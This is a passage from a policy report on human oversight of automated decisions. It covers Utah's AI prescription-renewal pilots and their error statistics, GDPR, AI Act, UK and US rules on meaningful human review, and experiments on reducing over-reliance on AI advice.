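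Under the agreement, the first phase covers 250 patients in total, and doctors must review every decision for the next 1,000. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers, but some other published accounts differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and a law firm's summary, Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, apply the 250 to each category of drug, which would make the first phase much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10 per cent of cases in the second phase.

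The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. No result would therefore automatically stop the pilot, although the state can end it at any time for any reason.

One clause shows that a doctor can have formal authority over a prescription while the AI has effective authority. The state agreed not to discipline doctors who rely on the AI, have no contact with the patient and serve only as the named prescriber. From the second phase on, a renewal could go out under the name of a doctor who had not seen it. The clause protects that doctor from becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, at least in professional discipline, though patients can still sue.

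### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state recommending that it suspend the pilot immediately. They said they had learned of it only after it went live. They also argued that each refill requires a judgement about the dose, side effects and other drugs, so refills are not routine paperwork, and that a patient who keeps renewing without that judgement may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

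The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main reason was that a doctor was still approving every renewal in the pilot's first phase. It also assured the board that Doctronic's AI was "strictly prohibited" from starting new prescriptions, changing treatment plans or handling controlled substances. It invited the board to review the results and noted that the board's role was advisory.

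The board's chair, Alan Smith, later gave his view of how the state had treated the board: "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), which carries the interview, adds that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state says several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and that it adopted many of their suggestions. Both accounts can be true. Advisers chosen by an office can improve its plan, but they have less power to stop it than a board with a vote would.

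### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91 per cent of the time, and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases. For 97 per cent of all recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate.

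Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The first doctor questioned six or seven of these, and in about two cases the second doctor did not support renewal either. The AI referred the other 28, and doctors thought it was right to refer about 19 of them and too cautious with about nine.

The 91 per cent figure is more informative than the 97 per cent, because the second doctor saw only the disputed cases, so the extra review could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. Doctors often disagree, and a second doctor would probably have questioned some of the 65 or so renewals that the first one approved. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had collected, and might not have noticed if it had failed to ask a question. All the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

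Doctronic's proposal had cited a higher figure, from a study co-written by the company's founders, in which the AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care visits. Renewals are a different task, so the pilot doesn't refute that result, but it shows why a state should measure performance on the task it is about to delegate, as Moor recommended in 1979.

The state reported no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that the risk in disputed cases was "minor-to-moderate" at most, and that outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

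### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose the first phase ends without a single serious error. If the AI's true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, since a clean record would be unlikely if the rate were any higher:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
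|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A first phase with no serious errors would therefore still be compatible with a serious error in one case in 84. After 1,000 clean cases, the limit would be about one in 330. At that rate, a system handling 100,000 renewals a year could make as many as 300 serious errors. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases.

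These limits also depend on the reviewing doctors noticing every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit after 250 clean cases doubles to 2.4 per cent. The limits also hold only if later cases resemble the early ones. With about 190 drugs on the list and 250 patients, most drugs will come up only once or twice. A drug that accounts for one request in 500 has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing, in which case a clean record would provide no evidence about the dangers of renewing it.

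The system must also stay the same. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had been too cautious about. That might help many patients. But if the AI then approves cases it would once have referred, the first phase will not have tested those approvals, and the count for them should restart from zero.

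In the third phase, doctors find problems much more slowly. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes three serious errors. If doctors review a random 5 per cent, they will wait about seven months on average before their sample includes a serious error, and by then the errors will have affected about 20 patients. Reviewing 10 per cent would roughly halve the wait. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal the problem sooner, but a patient who stays on an outdated dose may have no reason to complain.

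The agreement also does not provide for a comparison group whose doctors renew prescriptions in the ordinary way. Without one, more cases could make the error rate more accurate but would not show whether patients are safer with the AI, because doctors make serious errors too, and some patients come to harm when they run out of a drug while waiting for an appointment.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

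Utah's next agreement on prescriptions was narrower and stricter. Legion's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, and must refer a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. According to a Utah Department of Commerce briefing that compares the two programmes, the AI must reach more than 98 per cent agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescriptions go out, and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

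If the state measured agreement the same way for both companies, Doctronic's early results, at 97 per cent agreement, would have failed the first of these tests. Passing it would not prove much, because Legion could pass with up to four disagreements in 250 requests, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6 per cent. Like Doctronic, Legion is not allowed to start new prescriptions.

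In October 2026, another company, Nolla Health, announced that Utah had authorised its AI to do that. Adults with acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles with a phone, and the app can then prescribe a treatment. The AI can prescribe only drugs applied to the skin, cannot treat severe acne and must choose from treatment plans approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

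Nolla says in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) that two doctors must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The app then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews every case at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, plus any case with a side effect or a referral. To move up a stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes a single doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.

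A first prescription gives the AI more to decide than a renewal does. When Doctronic's system renews a blood pressure drug, a clinician has already diagnosed the condition and chosen the treatment. Nolla's app has to judge whether the spots on a face are acne, how bad they are and what to use. Nolla's AI therefore has more authority, but it is probably less dangerous, because a mistake with an acne cream will usually do less harm than one with a blood thinner, which Doctronic's system may renew.

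### Creep or staged delegation?

A good deal of evidence suggests that Utah is delegating deliberately. Each company has a signed agreement that names the decisions being delegated and lasts 12 months unless the state extends it. Doctors check everything at first. Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment with AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* predicted that the pilot would "swiftly" become one of the first large deployments of an autonomous system in medicine, but doctors were still reviewing every renewal six months after the launch.

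The state has also responded to criticism by tightening its terms. *Policy Memorandum* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), dated 6 May, proposed taking flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, off Doctronic's list and requiring extra questions and regular doctor's visits for people on blood thinners. It also called for Doctronic to delete a line in its terms of service claiming the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The later *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which covers Nolla, bans such disclaimers from the start. Nolla consulted the medical board before launching, and the state now has a joint working group with the board. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state is also bringing in outside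 evaluators.

There is also evidence of creep, beginning with the companies' plans. In its proposal, Doctronic called refills an "ideal starting point" and looked forward to AI managing chronic conditions. By March, its co-founder Matt Pavelle had told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI might soon prescribe for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections. The company was open about these ambitions, but they give it a reason to treat each approval as an argument for the next.

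In April, Utah promised that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. Within six months, the state approved Nolla to do so. The approval did not break the promise, which applied only to Doctronic, but it showed that the promise did not limit what Utah would let other AI systems do. Doctronic's results could not have justified the new step, because renewing a drug that a clinician chose is poor evidence of an ability to choose one.

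The May memorandum is a clear example of how a baseline can move. In it, the office considers whether Doctronic should need a patient's full medical record before renewing a drug, and recommends asking for the record but not requiring it. One reason it gives is that pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics already renew drugs without full records. The office concedes that this comparison is imperfect, because a missing record matters most in long-term illness. Holding AI to the standard that people actually meet is fair, but some of these practices began as exceptions, such as the emergency refill that a Utah pharmacist may give without the prescriber's authorisation. The office is using them to help justify a routine service.

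Official descriptions of the AI's role have also been inconsistent. When the pilot launched, Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind it, said that it followed the principle of "doctor, not device" and that automation would support human judgement without replacing it (TechBuzz News, 2026). The state's announcement called the AI autonomous. Cullimore's description fits the first phase, but in the third, at least 90 per cent of the renewals that the AI approves would go through without a doctor seeing them. A voter who remembered only the slogan would not know that the role had changed, which is close to what Koops means by function creep.

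Each agreement on its own is delegation, because an office with the legal power to do so handed over particular decisions within stated limits. The programme as a whole is harder to classify, because Utah's legislators voted for a way to test AI in any industry and left the office to decide whether AI should prescribe drugs. By October the office had approved two more pilots, August AI for refills and Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy. The state could make the choice more deliberate by setting pass marks for every company before its pilot begins and asking legislators to vote specifically on whether AI should prescribe before the state renews or expands the agreements.

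## What does the law require of the person who decides?

Utah had to relax its rule on who may prescribe before an AI could renew prescriptions. Laws on automated decisions, by contrast, usually leave an organisation fairly free to use software that helps a person decide, but impose a ban or extra duties when the software decides by itself. These laws differ on where helping ends and deciding begins.

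### The credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the rule to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

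There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Health data get stricter protection, and disability claims contain a lot of health data. In practice, an EU benefits agency that wanted a model to refuse these claims by itself would need a law allowing it for reasons of substantial public interest.

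Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so the obvious way around it is to add a person. European regulators anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review".

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a subtler way around it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

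The Court disagreed. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way. Otherwise, a company could escape Article 22 by calling its score preparatory. The applicant would also be unable to get an explanation, since SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

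The ruling comes close to recognising effective authority in law. The bank had the formal right to lend or refuse, but the Court looked at what determined the outcome. In a later case (C-203/22), the Court held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a court or regulator, which can decide what the person may see.

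Regulators have begun to impose large penalties under Article 22. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports a fine announced in October 2026. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the Dutch regulator found that these decisions were fully automated. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. The case gives little guidance on how the law treats weak human review, because the regulator found no human decision at all.

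Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed on their position in October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations between the EU institutions come next.

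### From a score to a recommendation or a summary

A model's recommendation to refuse a disability claim resembles a credit score. If officials follow it in almost all cases, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the recommendation is the decision and that Article 22 still applies even though an official signs it. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, which is partly why the Court worried about a gap in protection. An agency that runs its own model can't send a claimant elsewhere for an explanation. If it buys the model from a vendor, though, it may know as little about the recommendation as the bank knew about the score.

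The "almost all cases" test is also hard to apply to a good model, because careful officials would follow its recommendations in almost all cases too. The agency could learn more by having officials decide a sample of claims without seeing the recommendations. If they refuse nearly the same claims that the model recommends refusing, the model is mostly predicting their decisions, not determining them.

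The ruling is harder to apply to summaries. A neutral summary of an asylum interview is probably not a decision in the Court's sense, because it gives the caseworker no score or conclusion to follow. A summary that calls the claimant's account inconsistent is closer to a decision, because it evaluates the person. But a summary can also affect the outcome by omitting a fact, such as a brother's arrest, and Article 22 offers little protection against that. The legal opinion on the Home Office's tools relied instead on the caseworker's duty to consider every material fact.

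The list that ranks benefit awards for review is a better match than the summary, because it scores people and determines whom officials investigate. A court would still have to decide whether an investigation affects someone significantly enough.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system before anyone uses it to make a decision. Its oversight rule covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for public benefits, asylum, credit and recruitment. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

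- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 places the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name to it. The provider must build in oversight measures, specify measures for the organisation using the system (the deployer), or do both. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* sets out.

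*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines why this division of duties may not work well for automation bias. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where workload and management affect it. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that this duty would be easy to enforce. A provider could add a warning that users may over-rely on the system, and a regulator would struggle to show that this was not enough. Awareness may not achieve much either, since wrong advice misled even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

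Most of Article 14 concerns what overseers must be able to do rather than what they must do in each case. The one exception is that when a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate.

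The AI Act also distinguishes between supporting a decision and making one. Under Article 6, a system in one of the listed fields is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. Systems that profile people are excluded from this exemption, so a credit-scoring system could not qualify, but a vendor could plausibly argue that a summariser does. The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument that its score was only preparatory, whereas the AI Act accepts preparatory work as a ground for lighter rules.

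None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment to the Act, which the member states gave final approval on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. An agency that installs a high-risk system today may therefore use it for a year before Article 14 applies.

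### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make such decisions far more freely. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The safeguards give people the right to receive information about the decision, make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for health and other sensitive data, so the rules have loosened less for disability claims than for loans.

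The data protection regulator, the ICO, explains what it counts as meaningful in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
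- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. A person's involvement can be meaningful even when software supplies all the evidence. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the record before deciding to issue a warning.

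The ICO also expects a person to review every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions without any human involvement. The 180 letters a day that the benefits agency sends unread after filtering would therefore be solely automated decisions, even if the agency later checked a random sample. The agency would need a legal basis and safeguards for them. A British regulator would likewise regard most renewals in the third phase of Utah's pilot as automated.

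The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions is not yet final, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming in November 2026. The ICO will also write a statutory code of practice. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, which they need not do with ordinary guidance.

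*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains an odd result of the new test. Once a person is meaningfully involved, the four safeguards no longer apply, however much the model influenced the outcome. A claimant refused by a model alone has a right under data protection law to an explanation and to challenge the decision, but a claimant refused by an official on the same model's advice does not. The second claimant may still have other rights, such as a benefits appeal.

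Huq suggests filling the gap with an older rule that public authorities must inform themselves properly before deciding. The rule comes from a 1970s case in which the education secretary ordered Tameside council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select grammar school pupils in time without the teachers' cooperation, but he had not checked, and he lost the case. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on a model must likewise know the facts of the case and have reasonable grounds to think the system is suitable and reliable.

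This would rightly put the duty on the agency, which can discover a model's error rate in a way that an official with one file cannot. But the duty may be hard to enforce, because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, and an agency that ran one small pilot might pass that test. Huq thinks the standard can become more demanding in practice as reliance on the model grows. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law whom Huq discusses, questions whether it is enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights.

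### Clinical software in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Whether clinical software counts as one depends partly on whether the professional can check the basis of its recommendations. Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a medical device in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets that exclusion.

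Software must meet four conditions to qualify. First, it must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from a heart monitor. Second, it must work with medical information. Third, its recommendations must be for a health professional. Fourth, it must let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software. A tool that finds polyps in colonoscopy images fails the first condition, even if a doctor can easily check its findings. A chatbot that advises patients directly fails the third.

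The review condition suits a program like MYCIN better than a language model, whose stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. The professional therefore needs something else to check, such as the patient's record or a cited source. But a citation can seem to support a wrong answer, as one did for dermatologists who used CORA. The law also requires only that a professional be able to review the basis for an answer, so the software doesn't become a device if a doctor never does.

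The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026, and the most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, such software generally counted as a medical device, so makers had a reason to offer several options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But judging that only one option is appropriate is already much of the clinical decision, and if the software uses a language model, that judgement may come from the model.

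Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that many existing policies remain. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a "significant shift", but that description also covers new guidance on wellness products and the withdrawal of a third document in the same week. The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote AI innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, and that the FDA issued it without inviting public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

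### Insurers' doctors and judges

Since January 2025, a California law known as SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. State regulators can inspect the software.

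The ban covers denials, delays and changes, but not approvals, so a human must check the decisions where a mistake is most likely to hurt the patient. The law also lists what the professional must consider, which gives an investigator specific things to check. It sets no minimum time for this review, so an insurer's doctor with a long queue of recommended denials could treat the list as a formality.

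Judges already have the formal authority that other laws try to protect, so guidance for them focuses on how they use it. In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance, revised in October 2025, makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It accepts that AI can summarise long texts if the judge takes care that the summary is accurate, but recommends against using AI for legal analysis or for research the judge cannot verify. Judges who follow the guidance do not generally have to disclose how they prepared a judgment.

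This is closer to professional ethics than to regulation. The parties can read a judge's reasons and appeal, so they can expose an invented case, as litigants did in Mississippi and New Jersey. They are less likely to discover that a summary led the judge to overlook part of the evidence.

### The tests side by side

| Rule | What triggers it | What the person must do | What could show compliance |
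|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing, including a score that others rely on strongly | Take a real part, not a token one | Decisions made with and without the score, and how often they differ |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | A high-risk system | Be able to understand, question, override and stop it | Design documents, training records and tests with real overseers |
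| UK GDPR, Article 22A | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Review each decision before it takes effect, with power to change it | Records of each review and the time it took |
| US clinical software | Software that fails any of the four conditions for exclusion | Be able to review the basis of a recommendation | The sources and explanations in the product, tested on clinicians |
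| California, SB 1120 | An insurer's denial, delay or change on grounds of medical necessity | Make the determination from the patient's own circumstances | The clinician's licence, notes and reasons |
| Guidance for judges, England and Wales | Any use of AI in judicial work | Check the material and take responsibility for it | The published reasons, and an appeal |

The GDPR, the UK rules and SB 1120 focus on individual decisions, while the AI Act and the American device rules focus mainly on the product. A vendor could comply fully with the product-focused rules and still sell the system to an office that gives its staff 90 seconds per case. The last column lists evidence an organisation could produce, only some of which the laws require.

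### Do these tests reward nominal review?

These laws give agencies a strong incentive to use the loophole Green described, having a person who only clicks a button. An EU benefits agency that openly let a model refuse claims would need a law authorising it, and would have to give claimants safeguards and explanations. If it instead paid one official to approve 200 refusals in five hours, it could say a person had made every decision. The British test creates a similar incentive, because the four safeguards don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved.

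Regulators say such an official does not count. The European guidelines rule out token review, and the ICO's draft requires active review by someone with the training, information and authority to change the result. On this reading, the agency is making automated decisions unlawfully.

That is a good answer in law, but it depends on someone discovering what happens inside the agency. A refused claimant sees only a letter with an official's name on it. Uber could not even claim that a human had reviewed its decisions, yet it was not fined until 2026 for incidents that began in 2018, after 171 French drivers had complained. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance, cites evidence that organisations apply its standard of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

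A regulator could easily expose some nominal reviews by dividing an official's working hours by the number of decisions, which might show that the official had only 90 seconds to read a 140-page file. Proving that a slower review works is much harder, because an official may have the training, authority and time that the ICO asks for and still accept most of the model's errors, as participants in many experiments did. None of these laws expressly requires an organisation to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. Article 14 comes closest, because it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act should draw on research into automation bias.

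Under Britain's more permissive approach, a lender that can lawfully automate a decision and let the applicant challenge it may have less reason to pay someone to sign off on the decision without reviewing it. An openly automated decision with a real right of appeal could serve the applicant better than a decision that a person only nominally makes and the applicant can't appeal. But the lender then relies on applicants to find its mistakes, and some of the people it wrongly refuses will never contest the decision.

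## Which measures reduce over-reliance?

An agency can help its officials catch more of a model's errors by changing what they see, when they see it, or how they are managed. Almost anything that makes people more suspicious of a model will reduce over-reliance, but it may also make them reject more correct answers, which can cancel the benefit when the model is usually right. Checking also takes time, and people may find ways around a measure they dislike.

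### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think about a question before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a checklist or rule may require a doctor to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Software can prompt people for their own answer before showing the model's, or delay the model's answer.

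In an influential early test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. In all but one design, a simulated AI that was right on three-quarters of the questions made suggestions and explained them. Some of these designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and others added a forcing step. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

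| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64 to 48 per cent, but people without any AI still did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong. Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy, so it probably led people to miss some right answers when the AI was right. The averages imply that, on those questions, people found the ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with an explanation alone and 67 per cent with forcing.

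People also found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked the AI, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. On the harder task of choosing both the ingredient and the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, so an agency can't assume that it would help every official.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which AI recommendations biased judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce that bias. Chappidi and colleagues cite research in which forcing may have made automation bias worse. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the model's analysis did no better than those who saw it from the start.

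Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked what else might help once people have answered for themselves. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged. The other groups saw it with a warning to check it, saw it with the words the model was unsure of highlighted, or got hints instead of an answer.

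All three changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people use less of the advice, whether it was good or bad. The warning improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions but not on the jar task. Hints helped people keep their own right answers on both tasks, but made them take significantly longer. Highlighting had the least effect and worsened people's impressions. It had worked much better in the experiment on choosing cars, perhaps because people there could check the one figure marked in red by asking again, while readers can do less with a highlighted word in a long argument.

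People in the experiment by Bo and colleagues also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the advice than after right ones. An official's growing confidence therefore doesn't show that a measure is working.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer pieces of work. They had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for five writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained an error. Some participants first took a short quiz on what each step of the plan assumed. Others considered what would happen if an important step changed, and the rest did both or neither.

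People who took the assumptions quiz missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the "what if" questions missed the most. Neither group differed significantly from people who had no extra questions, and there was no significant difference in under-reliance or mental effort. An adjusted analysis in the same paper reverses the ranking of the groups. In that analysis, people also did better on the tasks with errors, which contradicts the unadjusted figures. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against the quiz. Participants thought that doing both exercises helped most, but the results don't show that it did.

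In a benefits office, the obvious form of cognitive forcing is to make officials record a provisional decision before they see the model's recommendation. They would have to read the file first, which would use up much of the time the model was meant to save. But the agency would then have the official's initial decision on every claim, which it needs to measure appropriate reliance.

### Signals of doubt

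A model can also indicate that a particular answer may be wrong. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". These phrases take almost no time to read, but they help only if the model uses them mainly when it is wrong, because a model that hedges every answer also discourages people from accepting correct ones.

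Expressing a system's confidence in numbers is not necessarily better than expressing it in words. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managing uncrewed vehicles could see how confident their automated adviser was. This did not help them use its advice more accurately or decide faster, and it did not change their workload or trust. Some earlier experiments found a benefit, but their participants were doing a second task at the same time and may have relied more on the confidence signal because they had less time to check the advice.

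A model signals doubt most strongly by abstaining. This keeps people from copying a wrong recommendation, but it may also change how they treat the recommendations the model does make. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI always gave advice. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions they saw only "No advice available."

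Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among the about 30 per cent of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3 per cent switched to the recommended option if the AI had sometimes abstained earlier, compared with 38.2 per cent if it had always advised. Among the rest, the corresponding figures were 68.1 and 73.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

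Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts willing to accept advice, rather than made them more willing. When their first choice was poor, those who always received advice accepted it 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. With abstention, the figures were 61 and 67 per cent. These experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, while the other participants reported no difference. The early and late figures are less certain than the main result because they come from only 182 answers.

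All of the advice in this experiment was good, so the experiment tested a remedy for under-reliance. The same remedy may increase over-reliance, because experts who become more willing to accept the remaining advice may also accept any errors in it. Wolczynski and colleagues also chose at random when the AI would abstain. In practice, a model should abstain when it is most likely to be wrong, which would improve the remaining advice and better justify people's greater willingness to accept it.

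### Traffic lights for diagnoses

The doctors in the first Lahore trial accepted wrong advice despite 20 hours of training. A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether signals of doubt would help. The researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians, all with some AI training, to two groups. Everyone worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

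One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation, as well as ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to remind them that it makes mistakes. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green only if all three ratings were 100 per cent.

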